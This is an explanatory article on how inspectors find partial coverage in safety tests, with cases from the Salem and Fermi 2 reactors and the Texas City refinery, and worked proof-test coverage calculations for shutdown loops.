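# How Inspectors Detect Partial Coverage in the Safety Testing of Complex Systems

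## What it means for a test to cover a system

In safety engineering, test coverage is the share of a system that a test has exercised and checked. A system can pass its safety test with parts untested because a spare set of equipment does the job of a set that has failed, a wire is missing from the drawings, or the test procedure skips a relay. Inspectors look for such gaps in nuclear plants, chemical plants, railway signalling and aircraft software. AI developers have a similar problem when they test a model in one form and release it in several.

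The difficulty appears even in a simple system, such as a cooling pump that has to start when the pressure in a pipe falls. So that a single fault cannot keep the pump from starting, the designers gave it two channels, A and B, which are parallel sets of equipment that can each start it. Each channel has its own pressure sensor, cable and relay (a switch that an electrical signal operates). Once a month a technician simulates low pressure at both sensors and checks whether the pump runs.

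| Channel A | Channel B | Does the pump start? | Test result |
|---|---|---|---|
| works | works | yes | pass |
| works | dead | yes | pass |
| dead | works | yes | pass |
| dead | dead | no | fail |

The technician sees the same thing in the first three rows, so a pass rules out only the last, in which both channels are dead. It proves that the shared starter, motor and pump work and that at least one channel does, but not which one. Suppose each channel independently has a one-in-ten chance of being dead on the day. The chance that both work is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81 percent, before the test, and 0.81 divided by 0.99, or about 82 percent, after a pass. The test is therefore excellent evidence that the pump can start today, but nearly worthless as evidence that it has a working spare channel. With four parallel channels, an end-to-end pass would still rule out only one of the sixteen combinations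 of working and dead channels.

The technician can do better by testing A with B disconnected, then testing B with A disconnected. Together, the two results distinguish all four rows. But if the technician forgets to reconnect B afterwards, a final end-to-end run will still pass.

Whether the monthly test is good enough depends on the test claim, which is the statement about the system that a passed test is meant to support. The end-to-end run supports the claim "The pump starts on low pressure", but it is hardly any evidence for "The pump starts on low pressure even if one channel fails", because channel A can start the pump and hide a dead relay in channel B. This is called masking, when one part produces the expected result and so conceals another part's failure. The dead relay is a latent failure, a fault that stays unnoticed until a test or a real demand reveals it. The probability that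 a system contains an undetected dangerous failure keeps rising until somebody finds the fault and repairs it, according to *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry*, guidance for inspectors from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE).

### Masking in a real reactor

Unit 1 of the Salem nuclear plant in New Jersey had two circuit breakers, either of which could shut down the reactor by opening. Each breaker had two devices that could open it, an undervoltage attachment and a shunt trip. The operator's manual switch operated both devices, but the automatic protection system operated only the undervoltage attachment.

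On 22 February 1983, during a routine startup at the Salem nuclear plant, the reactor received an automatic shutdown signal, but neither of its trip breakers opened. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) event summary, *LER No. 272/83-011 and -012*, an operator shut the reactor down by hand about three seconds later. Investigators then concentrated on why the shutdown had been manual and did not notice that both breakers had failed. Three days later both failed again, and this time about thirty seconds passed before the manual shutdown. The NRC's *Bulletin 83-01* (1983), issued that same day, left open whether the automatic signal or the operator had stopped the reactor on the 22nd. *Salem Restart Evaluation* (Dircks, 1983) reports that the utility recognised the first failure only on 26 February, when it re-examined the plant computer's printout of events after questions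 from the NRC. The reactor was at low power both times and suffered no damage, but *Anticipated transient without scram events at Salem* counts the episode as the first time an American commercial plant failed to shut down automatically on a valid signal.

The repair gave the reactor breakers the same truth table as the pump. The NRC required plants of this type to connect the automatic signal to the shunt trip as well, so that either device would open the breaker. This made each breaker more dependable, but it also meant that an ordinary test could pass with one device dead. NRC's *Technical Specifications for Generic Letter 83-28, Item 4.3* (1985) therefore required the test to "independently verify" both devices. The NRC thought it too strict to declare a breaker failed when one device still worked, so it gave plants 48 hours to repair the dead one. This allowance depends on the separate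 tests, which show that the other device still works when they find one dead.

### Three kinds of gap

To measure what a test covered, an inspector needs a system inventory, which lists the system's channels, components, pathways and configurations. Coverage is the share of those items that the test exercised. A configuration is one arrangement of the system, such as the pump with channel B disconnected. A pathway is a route that a signal, command or request can take through the system. The truth table left out one of the pump's pathways, which runs from a start button in the control room to the starter through its own cable. A crew may one day depend on this button to start the pump, although it is not a third channel because it cannot detect low pressure.

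If a part such as the button is missing from the inventory, no procedure will test it, and a reviewer who works from the same list will not notice. Something similar happened at Salem. Work orders from January 1983 classed maintenance on the breakers as unrelated to safety and exempt from quality review. Dircks records that when the NRC's team arrived in February, it was unclear which parts of the breakers, if any, the utility regarded as safety equipment. At first, even the maintenance procedure that the utility wrote after the failures had the wrong diagrams, which omitted the breakers' two trip devices and instead showed an overcurrent device they did not use. The NRC's *Required Actions Based on Generic Implications of Salem ATWS Events* (1983) made it a general requirement that reactor operators properly identify, in the documents that control their work, every component a safety function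 needs.

An inventory can also include a part that the test procedure never exercises. When the NRC's staff reviewed the redesigned breakers, they found that the test procedures did not verify the contacts of the control room's manual trip switch or the wiring behind it. Carelessness is one cause, but testing can also be impractical or dangerous. HSE points out that firing an explosion-suppressing powder canister destroys it, that some components are hard to test normally while the plant is running, and that testing others would expose workers to toxic material or dangerous pressure.

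A test can also exercise a part without anyone checking the result. The monthly pump test sends a signal through each of the two channels, but testers observe only the pump. Much the same gap appeared during a real demand at Salem on 22 February, when both breakers failed to respond to the signal and nobody discovered this until a closer look at the printout four days later. Sometimes the tester checks the wrong thing. Testers can check the wiring of the manual trip by measuring voltage at the breaker, but a status lamp is wired in parallel with the switch, so the meter can pick up voltage that came through the lamp. The NRC therefore wanted testers to remove the lamp from the circuit, or take some equivalent precaution, before trusting the reading.

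### Why a percentage needs its inventory

Coverage is the share of items in a stated inventory that a test exercised and whose results it checked. Suppose the technician disconnects channel B, tests channel A, sees the pump start and stops there. The system has eleven components: three in each channel, the shared starter, motor and pump, and the button and its cable.

| Inventory | Entries | Confirmed by the test | Coverage |
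|---|---|---|---|
| Safety functions | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| Channels | 2 | 1 | 50% |
| Components | 11 | 6 | 55% |
| Pathways that start the pump | 3 | 1 | 33% |

All four figures are correct. Leaving the button off the list would raise component coverage to 67 percent without any more testing. The percentage also does not reflect how important each part is. The one omitted entry may be a spare that nobody will ever need, or the only part that works when the system is needed.

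Whether a test counts as complete can depend on the wording of the list of parts it must cover. At the Duane Arnold plant in Iowa, the technical specifications, which are binding conditions of the plant's licence, defined a logic test as "a test of all relays and contacts". But the procedure isolated or blocked certain relay contacts in its first phase and bypassed them in its second, so neither phase tested them. NRC's *Information Notice No. 88-83* (1988) records that the operator had apparently taken "all relays and contacts" to exclude relay contacts, which would have made its test complete. The NRC's inspectors did not accept this reading, and the agency took enforcement action.

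Chemical engineers often measure coverage by counting failures instead of parts. Proof test coverage is the fraction of otherwise undetected dangerous failures that a periodic test would reveal. It has the same weakness as counting parts, because somebody has to list the failures. HSE observes that reliability calculations for safety systems typically assume that the test reveals every such failure, but actual tests sometimes do not, including in systems with redundant channels.

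### Realism and repetition

A test can reach every item on a sound inventory and still mislead. Incomplete coverage does not fully explain the Salem episode, because the utility did test the undervoltage attachments. It used them to trip one breaker a month, so each breaker was tested every two months. The NRC's staff still judged the programme ineffective because the breakers had failed so often.

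Part of the problem was the small number of tests. On 20 February both breakers opened properly in real reactor trips, and two days later neither did. A part that sticks occasionally will pass most single tests. The utility had the new attachments tested many more times. The manufacturer tested them 25 times before installation and the plant ran ten more tests afterwards, all without failures. Even so, a device that fails on 8% of demands would pass 35 independent tests about one time in twenty.

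Realism is a separate matter, and concerns whether the test conditions match those of a real demand. After the February failures, people lubricated the attachments and worked them by hand, and Dircks reports that investigators could not get them to fail again. They were testing the right part, but no longer in the condition in which it had failed. A technician who flicks the pump's relays back and forth before the monthly test does the same thing, perhaps with good intentions. Repeating the test does not help, because thirty-five passes by a clean new attachment are evidence only about clean new attachments. The NRC's staff thought the main cause of the failures was excessive wear, which poor lubrication and maintenance had accelerated. They wanted a longer programme of test cycles to determine when the parts needed replacing.

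Testing more often can do harm. The staff listed frequent operation among the possible contributors to the failures, and because of the extra wear they rejected the utility's proposal to exercise the shunt trips every week. Testing more often also cannot make up for what a test leaves out. HSE's *Partial Proof Testing Example* uses a valve to show that untested failure modes come to dominate the chance of failure, however often an operator tests the others.

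### Who tests, who inspects and who certifies

The developer or operator of a system tests it, an inspector checks the testing, and a certifier accepts or rejects the claim that rests on it. In HSE's arrangement, the company that runs a hazardous site carries out the periodic tests, and specialist inspectors verify that it has followed good practice. The glossary of the IAEA, the International Atomic Energy Agency, treats certification as one form of authorization, the written permission that a government body gives an operator to carry out specified activities. The glossary's nearest term to the inspector's job is independent assessment, which requires that assessors take no direct part in the work they assess, though they may still be employees of the same organisation. The same body can also act as both inspector and certifier, as the NRC does when it inspects and licenses reactors.

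The separation matters because the people who wrote the test usually wrote the inventory as well, and tend to overlook the same part in both. An inspector therefore asks the operator separately what is in the system, what the operator claims based on the test, and which parts the records show the test exercised, with the observed result for each. If a part is in the plant but not in the inventory, the inventory is incomplete. If a listed part has no entry in the test records, the test did not exercise it, and if the entry has no observed result, nobody checked the outcome.

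In *Testing of Safety-Related Logic Circuits* (1996), the NRC asked every American nuclear plant operator to compare its electrical drawings and logic diagrams with its test procedures, including parallel logic, interlocks and bypasses, and to correct any procedures that fell short. The agency had issued five notices about incomplete tests of safety circuits between 1988 and 1993, but similar cases kept appearing. Operators had to state in writing, under oath or affirmation, whether they would do the work, and later confirm that they had done it. The NRC estimated that each response would take an average of 2,000 hours. A comparison on paper cannot reveal a wire that the drawings omit or show that a technician followed the procedure.

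It is less clear how much danger the omissions posed. The NRC thought the incomplete tests had probably missed only very small portions of the circuits, and it knew of no real event in which a safety system had been unavailable because of them. It still asked for the reviews, because an essential component could stay broken for a long time without anyone knowing. The lack of known failures is some reassurance, but not much, because failures can go unnoticed. Salem's operators did not know that one had occurred on 22 February until somebody reread the printout.

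## Reactor protection circuits: comparing test procedures with wiring diagrams

A nuclear plant's protection logic consists of the circuits that turn sensor signals into emergency actions, such as shutting down the reactor or starting a cooling pump. In many American plants these circuits use relays. Each relay has contacts, which open or close a circuit when the relay operates. If contacts are wired in series, all of them must close before current can flow, but if they are in parallel, one is enough. The plant's licence requires the operator to test the logic at set intervals, and the NRC calls these tests surveillance tests.

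### Six notices

The NRC learned about gaps in the surveillance tests one plant at a time, and between October 1988 and March 1995 it sent operators six information notices about them. The first concerned the skipped relay contacts at Duane Arnold. Later notices covered emergency diesel generators, the circuits that detect low voltage on emergency power supplies, manual shutdown switches and the logic that starts emergency cooling. The sixth described new cases at six reactors. The NRC acknowledged that in most cases the circuits worked once the operator tested them properly.

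In an information notice, the NRC asks operators to consider whether a problem applies to their own plant, but does not require them to act or reply. The engineers who decided whether it applied could share the misunderstanding that the notice described. At Comanche Peak in Texas, the operator studied the 1991 notice on diesel generators and concluded that its own tests were adequate. According to *NRC Inspection Report 50-445/98-06, 50-446/98-06* (1998), the operator later found that this was wrong for one of the functions in question. In Michigan, Consumers Power Company promised to re-evaluate its written responses to three earlier notices and to have a second group of engineers review such evaluations in future.

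### Fermi 2: a wire between two tests

The NRC chose Fermi 2, another Michigan reactor, as its main example. If an emergency switchboard at the plant loses voltage, relays disconnect much of its equipment (load shedding) and start a diesel generator. A sequencer then reconnects the pumps and other loads in stages, because starting them all at once could overload the generator.

In July 1994, while the reactor held no fuel, an engineer was revising one of the procedures for testing this logic. Colleagues responsible for the instruments had asked for a check that it overlapped with their own procedures. Detroit Edison's *Licensee Event Report (LER) No. 94-003-02* (1994), which the operator had to send to the NRC, describes a gap that the check revealed in the testing of the logic that starts the residual heat removal pumps, which cool the reactor after shutdown. One set of procedures tested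 the instrument side of that logic and another tested the electrical side, but neither tested the conductors between the two sides.

Operators often test a long circuit in sections. In overlap testing, adjacent sections share a boundary. Suppose a signal passes through six points in order. The first test injects a signal at point 1 and reads it at point 3, and the second injects one at point 4 and reads it at point 6. Both tests will pass even if the wire from point 3 to point 4 is broken. Starting the second test at point 3 or earlier would cover that wire. An inventory of relays alone would not reveal the gap, because the two tests together may exercise every relay.

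An earlier check at Fermi 2 had missed the same gap. Detroit Edison wrote the procedures in 1988, after discovering that nobody was testing the load-shedding logic, but the staff who wrote them did not fully understand how much the tests needed to overlap. In 1991 the instrument staff asked the electrical maintenance staff to verify the overlap, and the reviewer did not recognise the problem. By 1994 the electrical and instrument engineers worked in the same group, and Detroit Edison thought that working together had taught the electrical engineers what a logic test had to include.

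After the discovery, the company immediately had to declare all four diesel generators inoperable because it had not fully tested the load-shedding logic, although it considered them otherwise functional.

### Two causes, one result

Detroit Edison then widened its review, and in September it found that the emergency cooling logic could start a diesel generator through several pathways that the tests did not check separately. A working pathway could therefore hide a failed one, as with the two channels in the pump example.

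Another test confirmed that the emergency cooling water system started, but not which signal had started it. The system starts either on a command from the load sequencer or when pressure falls in the normal cooling loop. If pressure in the normal loop had dropped during the test, the system would have started even if the sequencer command had failed. Testing the command requires either preventing the low-pressure signal or observing the command itself.

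The engineers found some of the gaps by comparing tests of equipment that should have been alike. Fermi 2 has two redundant divisions of emergency equipment. The tests for Division 1 checked that the control room's emergency lighting and an equipment cooler came back on after a power loss, but the tests for Division 2 checked neither. The company could not determine why the tests differed.

In October the review found cases in which testers had checked contacts but not the equipment those contacts controlled. For example, one contact was supposed to trip four water pumps when emergency cooling started, but the testers had not confirmed that the pumps' breakers opened.

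The revised tests that Detroit Edison had completed by the end of November 1994 were successful, and it reported no failed components. It also promised overlap drawings, which show where each electrical test begins and ends. In September 1995, an independent review that accompanied the drawings found that some tests did not confirm that the contacts in parallel with the one under test were open. If a parallel contact had welded shut, current would flow whether or not the tested contact closed. Detroit Edison's *Technical Specification Violation Due to Inadequate Surveillance Testing* (1995) calls this possible outcome a "false satisfactory test".

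This time the reactor was running at 96 percent power, and the company again had to declare all four generators inoperable. The NRC let it postpone the missing tests until the next outage. Detroit Edison argued that the hidden failures would be harmless because a welded contact would still connect the equipment to the generator, only too early. In the worst case, this would add about 185 horsepower to the generator's initial load. In tests before the plant opened, a generator had taken on about 800 horsepower more than its normal initial load of 2,000. This is a good argument for leaving the reactor running temporarily, but it depends on the welded contact staying welded. If a technician replaced it without testing its neighbour, the equipment might not start at all.

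### The comparison, step by step

In January 1996 the NRC issued Generic Letter 96-01, its request that every operator compare its drawings with its test procedures. It covered the reactor protection system, the shedding and sequencing of diesel generator loads, and the logic that starts the other main safety systems. The letter did not prescribe how to keep track of the comparison, but a reviewer can do it in five steps:

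1. Collect the schematics, which show the wires and contacts, and the logic diagrams, which show what conditions trigger each action. Collect every procedure that tests any part of these circuits.
2. Mark each contact, switch and parallel path on the drawings, along with each interlock, bypass and inhibit. An interlock allows an action only under a set condition, a bypass takes part of the logic out of use, and an inhibit blocks an action.
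3. For each marked item, find the procedure step that makes it operate and the observation that would be different if it had failed. Tick the item only if the procedure contains both.
4. Wherever one test ends and another begins, check that they share a boundary.
5. List everything without a tick. Correct any errors in the drawings, test the parts that no procedure has tested, and revise the procedures.

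The third step takes the most judgement. To test an inhibit, for instance, someone must try to trigger the action and confirm that nothing happens. Fermi 2 had no such test for a breaker that was supposed to stay open while the voltage was low. At the Beaver Valley plant in Pennsylvania, the monthly test of the control room's emergency ventilation included checking a red light labelled "Heater Energized". The reviewers saw from the drawings that the light could be on while the heater was off. The plant's revised test uses the temperature rise across the heater instead, according to Beaver Valley Power Station's *Generic Letter 96-01 Inadequate Surveillance Testing of Safety Related Logic Circuits* (1997).

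Parallel paths are easier to check in a matrix. In the simplified circuit below, either contact A or contact B can start a pump through a shared starter.

| Part of the circuit | Close A, with B confirmed open | Close B, with A confirmed open | Close both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact A and its wire | tested | not tested | masked by B |
| Contact B and its wire | not tested | tested | masked by A |
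| Shared starter and pump | tested | tested | tested |

The reviewer checks each row for at least one "tested" entry. A procedure that contains only the first test leaves contact B untested. A procedure that contains only the third test leaves both contacts untested, which is the weakness of the monthly pump test.

A test of the Unit 1 reactor at Beaver Valley Power Station had a gap of the first type. Auxiliary pumps supply water if the main feedwater pumps stop, and two parallel control-switch paths, one for each main pump, could start them. The test tripped the last main pump still running during a shutdown, so it exercised only one path. The equivalent test at Unit 2 exercised both. When the operator revised the Unit 1 test in April 1997, both paths worked.

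### The case for and against the letter

The NRC's staff had conceded that the tests had probably missed very little and that no failure was known to have resulted. Apart from the danger of a long-hidden fault, the NRC had two main reasons to go ahead. First, risk studies had identified an unavailable reactor protection system as a dominant contributor to possible core damage. Second, the accident analyses behind each plant's licence relied on assumptions that held only if the required tests were done. The staff added that if the automatic logic failed, operators would have to start safety systems by hand, with more chance of error.

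The estimated 2,000 hours per response is about a year's work for one person. A regulator would normally weigh that work against the benefit, but the NRC did not do the full analysis that its rules require for new demands on existing plants. It argued that the letter only enforced existing requirements that operators were failing to meet.

The NRC's draft letter, *Proposed Generic Communication Testing of Safety-Related Logic Circuits* (1995), asked operators to finish their reviews by the first refuelling outage that began at least 90 days after the letter. Ten reactor operators, two industry organisations and one individual commented on the draft. The final version extended the 90 days to a year and tied the comparison more closely to the tests each plant's licence required. While the letter was still a draft, the NRC said it might not penalise some of the violations operators found during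 their reviews, because it wanted them to look thoroughly.

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, an expert panel that advises the NRC, agreed that the problem needed a comprehensive response but did not favour the letter. In *Proposed Final Generic Letter, "Testing of Safety-Related Logic Circuits"* (1995), the committee suggested using the NRC's existing inspection programmes and mentioned an offer from the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, to help develop a more effective approach. Two members, Thomas Kress and William Shack, thought the requested work was reasonable and wanted the NRC to issue the letter.

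### What the reviews found

The results at Comanche Peak suggest that Kress and Shack were right. The plant's operator discovered that the test procedures, which dated from before the plant opened, left out more than 440 relay contacts and did not adequately test more than 60 others. An inspector who sampled a few procedures would have been unlikely to find all these gaps, which affected about ten licence requirements. The NRC recorded a violation but did not formally cite the operator, because the operator had found and corrected the problem itself.

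None of the contacts failed when the operator tested them, and the NRC concluded that the missed tests had posed little risk. The evidence supports this conclusion but doesn't rule out a low failure rate. If 500 contacts each had the same independent chance of being dead and all 500 passed, the failure rate could still be as high as about 0.6 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. At that rate, a plant with 500 such contacts could expect about three dead ones. Some of the tests at Comanche Peak's second reactor also still had to wait for its next shutdown.

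Indian Point 2, in New York State, shows what can go wrong when operators review their own test procedures. Its owner, Consolidated Edison, hired a contractor, who compared the drawings with the procedures between August and December 1995. The contractor supplied marked-up copies of both, with the boundaries of each test on the drawings. But the company had based the scope of the work on its reading of the NRC's draft letter, and did not reconsider it after the NRC issued the final letter or held a workshop on the letter in March 1996. In July 1997 the company told the NRC that it had completed the requested work.

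Eleven months later, an engineering analysis for unrelated design reviews found four parallel contacts that the plant had never tested individually. Any one of them could trigger the isolation of the feedwater supply. The next day the analysis found another untested contact, which signaled to the reactor protection system that the turbine had tripped. The company began a much wider search and was still finding gaps in January 1999. Consolidated Edison's *Deficiencies Identified in Surveillance Procedures for Testing of Safety-Related Logic* (1999) reports a total of 46 discrepancies from the company's investigations. Some were only errors in drawings or procedures, and others concerned alarms or spare parts of the circuit whose failure would not have prevented the safety function. The untested safety circuits that the company found during the 1998 outage all worked. The company blamed its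 failure to reassess the contractor's work and its weak oversight of the first review.

### What inspectors add

Anthony Gody, the NRC's inspector at Comanche Peak, watched tests, reviewed procedures, interviewed staff and checked that the operators declared equipment out of service when they should, rather than repeating the company's comparison from scratch. He found that the company had planned to run one of the missing tests with the reactor at power, although the licence required a shutdown. He also found that the company had known about one group of untested interlocks since September 1995 but did not report them until March 1998, because it had not realised that its licence required those tests.

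The NRC's inspector also noticed a gap that no wiring diagram would show. The plant's diesel generators were designed for intake air of up to 110°F, but summers in that part of Texas can be hotter. The operator had concluded that the generators had enough spare capacity, which Gody thought reasonable, but nobody was monitoring the air temperature. The company started monitoring it after he raised the matter.

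Inspectors found that staff at the Diablo Canyon and South Texas plants operated circuit breakers before testing them, which could free a sticking mechanism. Plants test only a fraction of these breakers in each refuelling outage and use the results to justify relying on the rest. The NRC's *Generic Communication and Compliance Activities* explains that a pass after such preparation does not justify relying on the untested breakers, because they have not been prepared in the same way.

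Inspectors who compare test procedures with wiring diagrams also assume that the diagrams match the installed wiring. Before Fermi 2 received its licence, NRC inspectors found discrepancies in its electrical and instrument installations that construction checks and pre-operational tests had missed, and the owner had to reinspect almost all of those installations.

Even when the drawings are right, a tick does not prove that the tester compared the result with the right value. The 1994 review at Fermi 2 found some pass limits that were too loose, but not all of them. *Futility at the Utility* (2007), a report by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, describes an error in the tests of the plant's diesel generator protection system. The group likens the error to marking an exam with the wrong answer key. It entered the tests in August 1986 and, according to the group,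 nobody found it until August 2006, twelve years after the company began its search for untested circuits.

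## Chemical plant shutdown systems: calculating the effect of an incomplete test

Every six months, technicians at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, tested the high-level alarm on the blowdown drum, a vessel that received discharge from the relief valves on nearby equipment. The alarm had a float that was supposed to rise with the liquid and trip a switch. They commonly pushed the float up with a metal rod to see whether the alarm went off. This tested the switch, but not whether liquid would lift the float.

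On 23 March 2005, operators overfilled a distillation tower while starting it up. Liquid escaped through the tower's relief valves into a drum and out of the top of the drum's stack, and the resulting explosion and fire killed 15 people and injured 180. The drum's alarm did not go off. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) reports that investigators found a hole in the alarm's float and fluid inside it. They could not be certain when the hole had formed, but the fluid did not match the liquid from the tower, so they concluded that the float had probably been defective before the accident. The manufacturer recommended testing the float by raising the liquid level around it, which would have tested it properly. A working alarm would not have prevented the release, though the Board thought it might have given some people time to get away.

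The refinery's database of critical alarms listed this one under the wrong name, "Cooling Tower Sump Low Level", and gave no procedure for testing it. Procedures for other high-level alarms in the same unit specified using the rod. Operators had repeatedly reported trouble with the switch, and the maintenance staff responded by steam-cleaning its connecting pipes every week, but this cleaning could not reveal the hole either.

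The rod test still had some value because it could reveal a jammed switch. Engineers call the share of hidden dangerous failures that a test reveals its proof test coverage, and they use it to calculate how reliable the equipment is between tests.

### The shutdown loop and its safety level

An alarm works only if somebody responds to it. According to HSE, engineers typically assume that the operator in a well-designed system will fail to take the right action one time in ten. If a plant requires more reliable protection, it can use an automatic shutdown loop. On a storage tank, for example, a sensor detects that the level is too high, a logic unit signals a valve to close, and the valve shuts off the supply pipe. The loop protects the tank only if all three parts work.

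The loop does nothing for most of its life, so engineers rate it by its average probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that it will not work when the plant needs it. They calculate this probability separately for the sensor, the logic and the valve, then add the three results. Adding is accurate enough when the probabilities are small. Two international standards, IEC 61508 and IEC 61511, sort the totals into four safety integrity levels, which Green and Bell (2017), in *Proof Testing*, set out as follows:

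| Safety integrity level | Average probability of failure on demand | Factor by which the loop reduces the risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 |

These bands apply to loops that have to act no more than about once a year. To earn a level, a loop needs a low enough probability of failure and must also meet other requirements in IEC 61508, such as how many faults its design must tolerate.

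### Deriving the formula

Suppose that dangerous failures which the loop's automatic self-checks cannot detect occur at a constant rate, λ, per hour. If a perfect test has just shown that everything works, the probability that the loop is dead t hours later is 1 − e^(−λt). As long as this is small, it is very close to λt. It therefore climbs in a straight line from zero to λτ, where τ is the number of hours between tests, and its average is half the final value:

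Average probability of failure ≈ λ × τ/2

Considering a single fault gives the same result. On average it occurs halfway between two tests, so it stays hidden for τ/2 hours.

Now suppose that the test can reveal only some of the faults. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Imperfect Proof-Testing*, divide the failure rate accordingly. If PTC is the proof test coverage, faults that the test can reveal occur at a rate of PTC × λ and stay hidden for τ/2 hours on average. The remaining faults occur at a rate of (1 − PTC) × λ. They stay hidden until an overhaul makes the equipment as good as new, which takes T/2 hours on average if overhauls are T hours apart. Adding the two contributions, and ignoring the time that repairs take, gives:

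Average probability of failure ≈ PTC × λ × τ/2 + (1 − PTC) × λ × T/2

As an example, Rausand and Lundteigen use a failure rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour, or about one dangerous failure in 114 years. The operator tests the loop every year (8,760 hours) and overhauls it every ten years (87,600 hours), and the yearly test has a coverage of 80 percent. The formula gives:

- faults that the yearly test can reveal: 0.8 × 10⁻⁶ × 8,760/2 = 0.0035
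- faults that only the overhaul can reveal: 0.2 × 10⁻⁶ × 87,600/2 = 0.0088
- total: 0.0123

With a perfect yearly test, the total would be 0.0044. The incomplete test makes the loop nearly three times as likely to fail and lowers it from level 2 to level 1. The fifth of failures that the test misses accounts for about 71 percent of the actual total, because each of those faults stays hidden ten times as long.

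More frequent testing does not help much. Even if the operator tested the loop every hour, the total would be 0.0088. Testing every four months would barely bring it back into level 2, at 0.0099. Raising the coverage of the yearly test to 90 percent would lower the total more than testing every four months, to 0.0083, and so would an overhaul every seven years, to 0.0096.

The loop also becomes steadily less reliable between overhauls, which the average does not show. In the first year after an overhaul, its average probability of failure is 0.0044, the same as with a perfect test, because the untestable faults have not had time to build up. By the tenth year it is about 0.020. If the operator never overhauls the loop, those faults can remain until the plant needs the loop. Even with overhauls, an emergency may well expose a fault first if emergencies are too frequent. HSE therefore advises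 that real demands should be considerably rarer than the least frequent test, which for this loop is once in ten years.

### Realistic conditions and real repairs

The formula for a perfect test also assumes that test conditions match those of a real demand, that the test does not cause new faults, and that repairs leave the equipment as good as new. Rausand and Lundteigen regard these assumptions as unrealistic but sometimes close enough. They were far from true of the instruments on the overfilled tower at Texas City.

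The tower's level transmitter measured the level by the buoyancy of a submerged weight, so technicians had to set it for the density of the liquid. Its data sheet dated from 1975, when the tower was part of a different process. When investigators submerged the sensor in process liquid at ordinary outdoor temperature, it read slightly below 100 percent, so a technician who checked it at that temperature would have seen an almost correct reading. But during the accident the liquid was about 300°F and much less dense, and the transmitter read 78 percent while the tower overflowed.

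The tower also had a separate high-level alarm, which staff had reported as faulty several times in the previous two years. Maintenance records showed several completed work orders for it, but workers told the U.S. Chemical Safety Board that nobody had finished the repairs. The formula assumes that every fault a test reveals is repaired, so it would have greatly underestimated this alarm's probability of failure.

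Reviewers of the unit's relief system had cited the transmitter and this alarm as reasons why overfilling was not a credible danger. The refinery still left both off its list of critical instruments.

### Testing a valve without closing it

The valve is often the hardest part of a loop to test, because closing it can shut down the plant. Shutting down and restarting are expensive and carry risks. Many plants therefore use partial stroke testing, in which the operator moves the valve a short way towards its closed position, typically 5 to 20 percent of its travel, and then back.

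A partial-stroke test shows whether the valve is stuck. *An Examination of the Effectiveness of Proof Testing Regimes* (Kriescher, 2025) points out that it cannot show whether the valve would close completely, close fast enough or leak once closed. Operators still run full tests and use the partial-stroke test between them.

HSE gives an example with invented failure rates. It includes a solenoid, a small electrical valve that releases air so that the main valve can close.

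| Failure | Failures per year | Does a partial stroke reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Solenoid does not release the air | 0.005 | yes |
| Valve sticks open | 0.004 | yes |
| Valve does not close fully, or leaks | 0.001 | no |
| Other, unknown failures | 0.006 | no |

If the operator tests the valve only by closing it fully every four years, its average probability of failure is 0.016 × 4/2, or 0.032. Adding a partial stroke test every three months cuts this to 0.015. More frequent partial tests cannot reduce it below 0.014, the contribution from the two kinds of failure that the partial test does not reveal.

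Most of that 0.014 comes from the "unknown" row. An analyst could easily leave this row out, because nobody can say what it contains. Doing so would raise the calculated coverage of the partial test from 56 to 90 percent and lower the valve's calculated probability of failure from 0.015 to about 0.003. The valve would then be in the range for level 2 instead of level 1, even though neither the valve nor the test had changed.

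An operator can use the improvement to make the plant safer, or to save money by doing full tests less often. In HSE's example, the partial tests would let the operator wait almost nine years between full tests and still get the original result of 0.032. But nearly all of the remaining risk would come from failures that the partial test cannot reveal, so the decision would depend on how accurately somebody had estimated their frequency.

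Partial testing can also create problems. Some operators fit a mechanical stop to keep the valve from moving too far, so it cannot shut down the process during the test. In another method, a worker holds down a switch until the valve moves, and holding it too long may shut down the plant. Frequent testing adds wear, especially to the solenoid.

### Estimating the coverage

To estimate the coverage of a test, an engineer lists the ways in which the equipment can fail dangerously, estimates what share of the failures each one accounts for, and multiplies each share by the chance that the test would reveal it. The sum is the coverage. Rausand and Lundteigen work through an example for a partial stroke test, using shares that they derived from an industry database and expert judgement:

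| Failure | Share of dangerous failures | Chance that the test reveals it | Contribution to coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valve does not start to move | 32% | 100% | 32% |
| Valve starts but does not close fully | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Valve starts late | 16% | 100% | 16% |
| Valve moves too slowly | 24% | 70% | 16.8% |
| Minor leak when closed | 12% | 0% | 0% |
| Major leak when closed | 8% | 0% | 0% |
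| Total | 100% | | 64.8% |

The engineer then reduces the total to allow for misleading test results, such as a faulty position indicator showing movement that did not happen. To calculate the reduction, the engineer answers ten weighted questions, including whether anyone has defined what counts as a successful test and whether the equipment measures how far the valve moved. In the example, the answers produce a score of 0.89, so the coverage is 64.8 percent × 0.89, or about 58 percent.

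The method makes it easy to find the judgements that matter most, such as the 70 percent for slow movement. The tester sees only the first part of the valve's travel and has to infer the rest. Coverage would be 43 percent if the test never revealed slow movement and 64 percent if it always did. The scoring of the questions is also generous. In the example, a "no" earns half marks, so a company that answered "no" to all ten questions would apparently score 0.5.

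### Why critics distrust the figures

Rausand and Lundteigen warn that a perfect formula cannot make up for an unrealistic coverage value. Kriescher reviews several authors who complain that there is little guidance on choosing this value. One of them, the reliability engineer David Smith, thinks the published values are probably based more on subjective judgement than on evidence, because few data on test results are available.

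The failure rates are uncertain too. Kriescher compared four industry databases and found that rates of dangerous failure for shutdown valve assemblies ranged from about 200 to 2,500 per billion hours. With a perfect yearly test, the lowest rate gives an average probability of failure of 0.0009 (level 3), and the highest gives 0.011 (level 1). Some of this spread may reflect real differences between valves and working conditions, but an engineer who can choose the database can greatly influence the result.

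Manufacturers often publish coverage values for their valves, but an operator may not perform the test that the value applies to. Kriescher notes that a manufacturer's figure for a full stroke test commonly includes a check for leaks, which operators often leave out because the pipework does not allow it. Leaving it out may be reasonable if slowing the flow is enough to prevent the accident, but the operator then can't use the manufacturer's figure.

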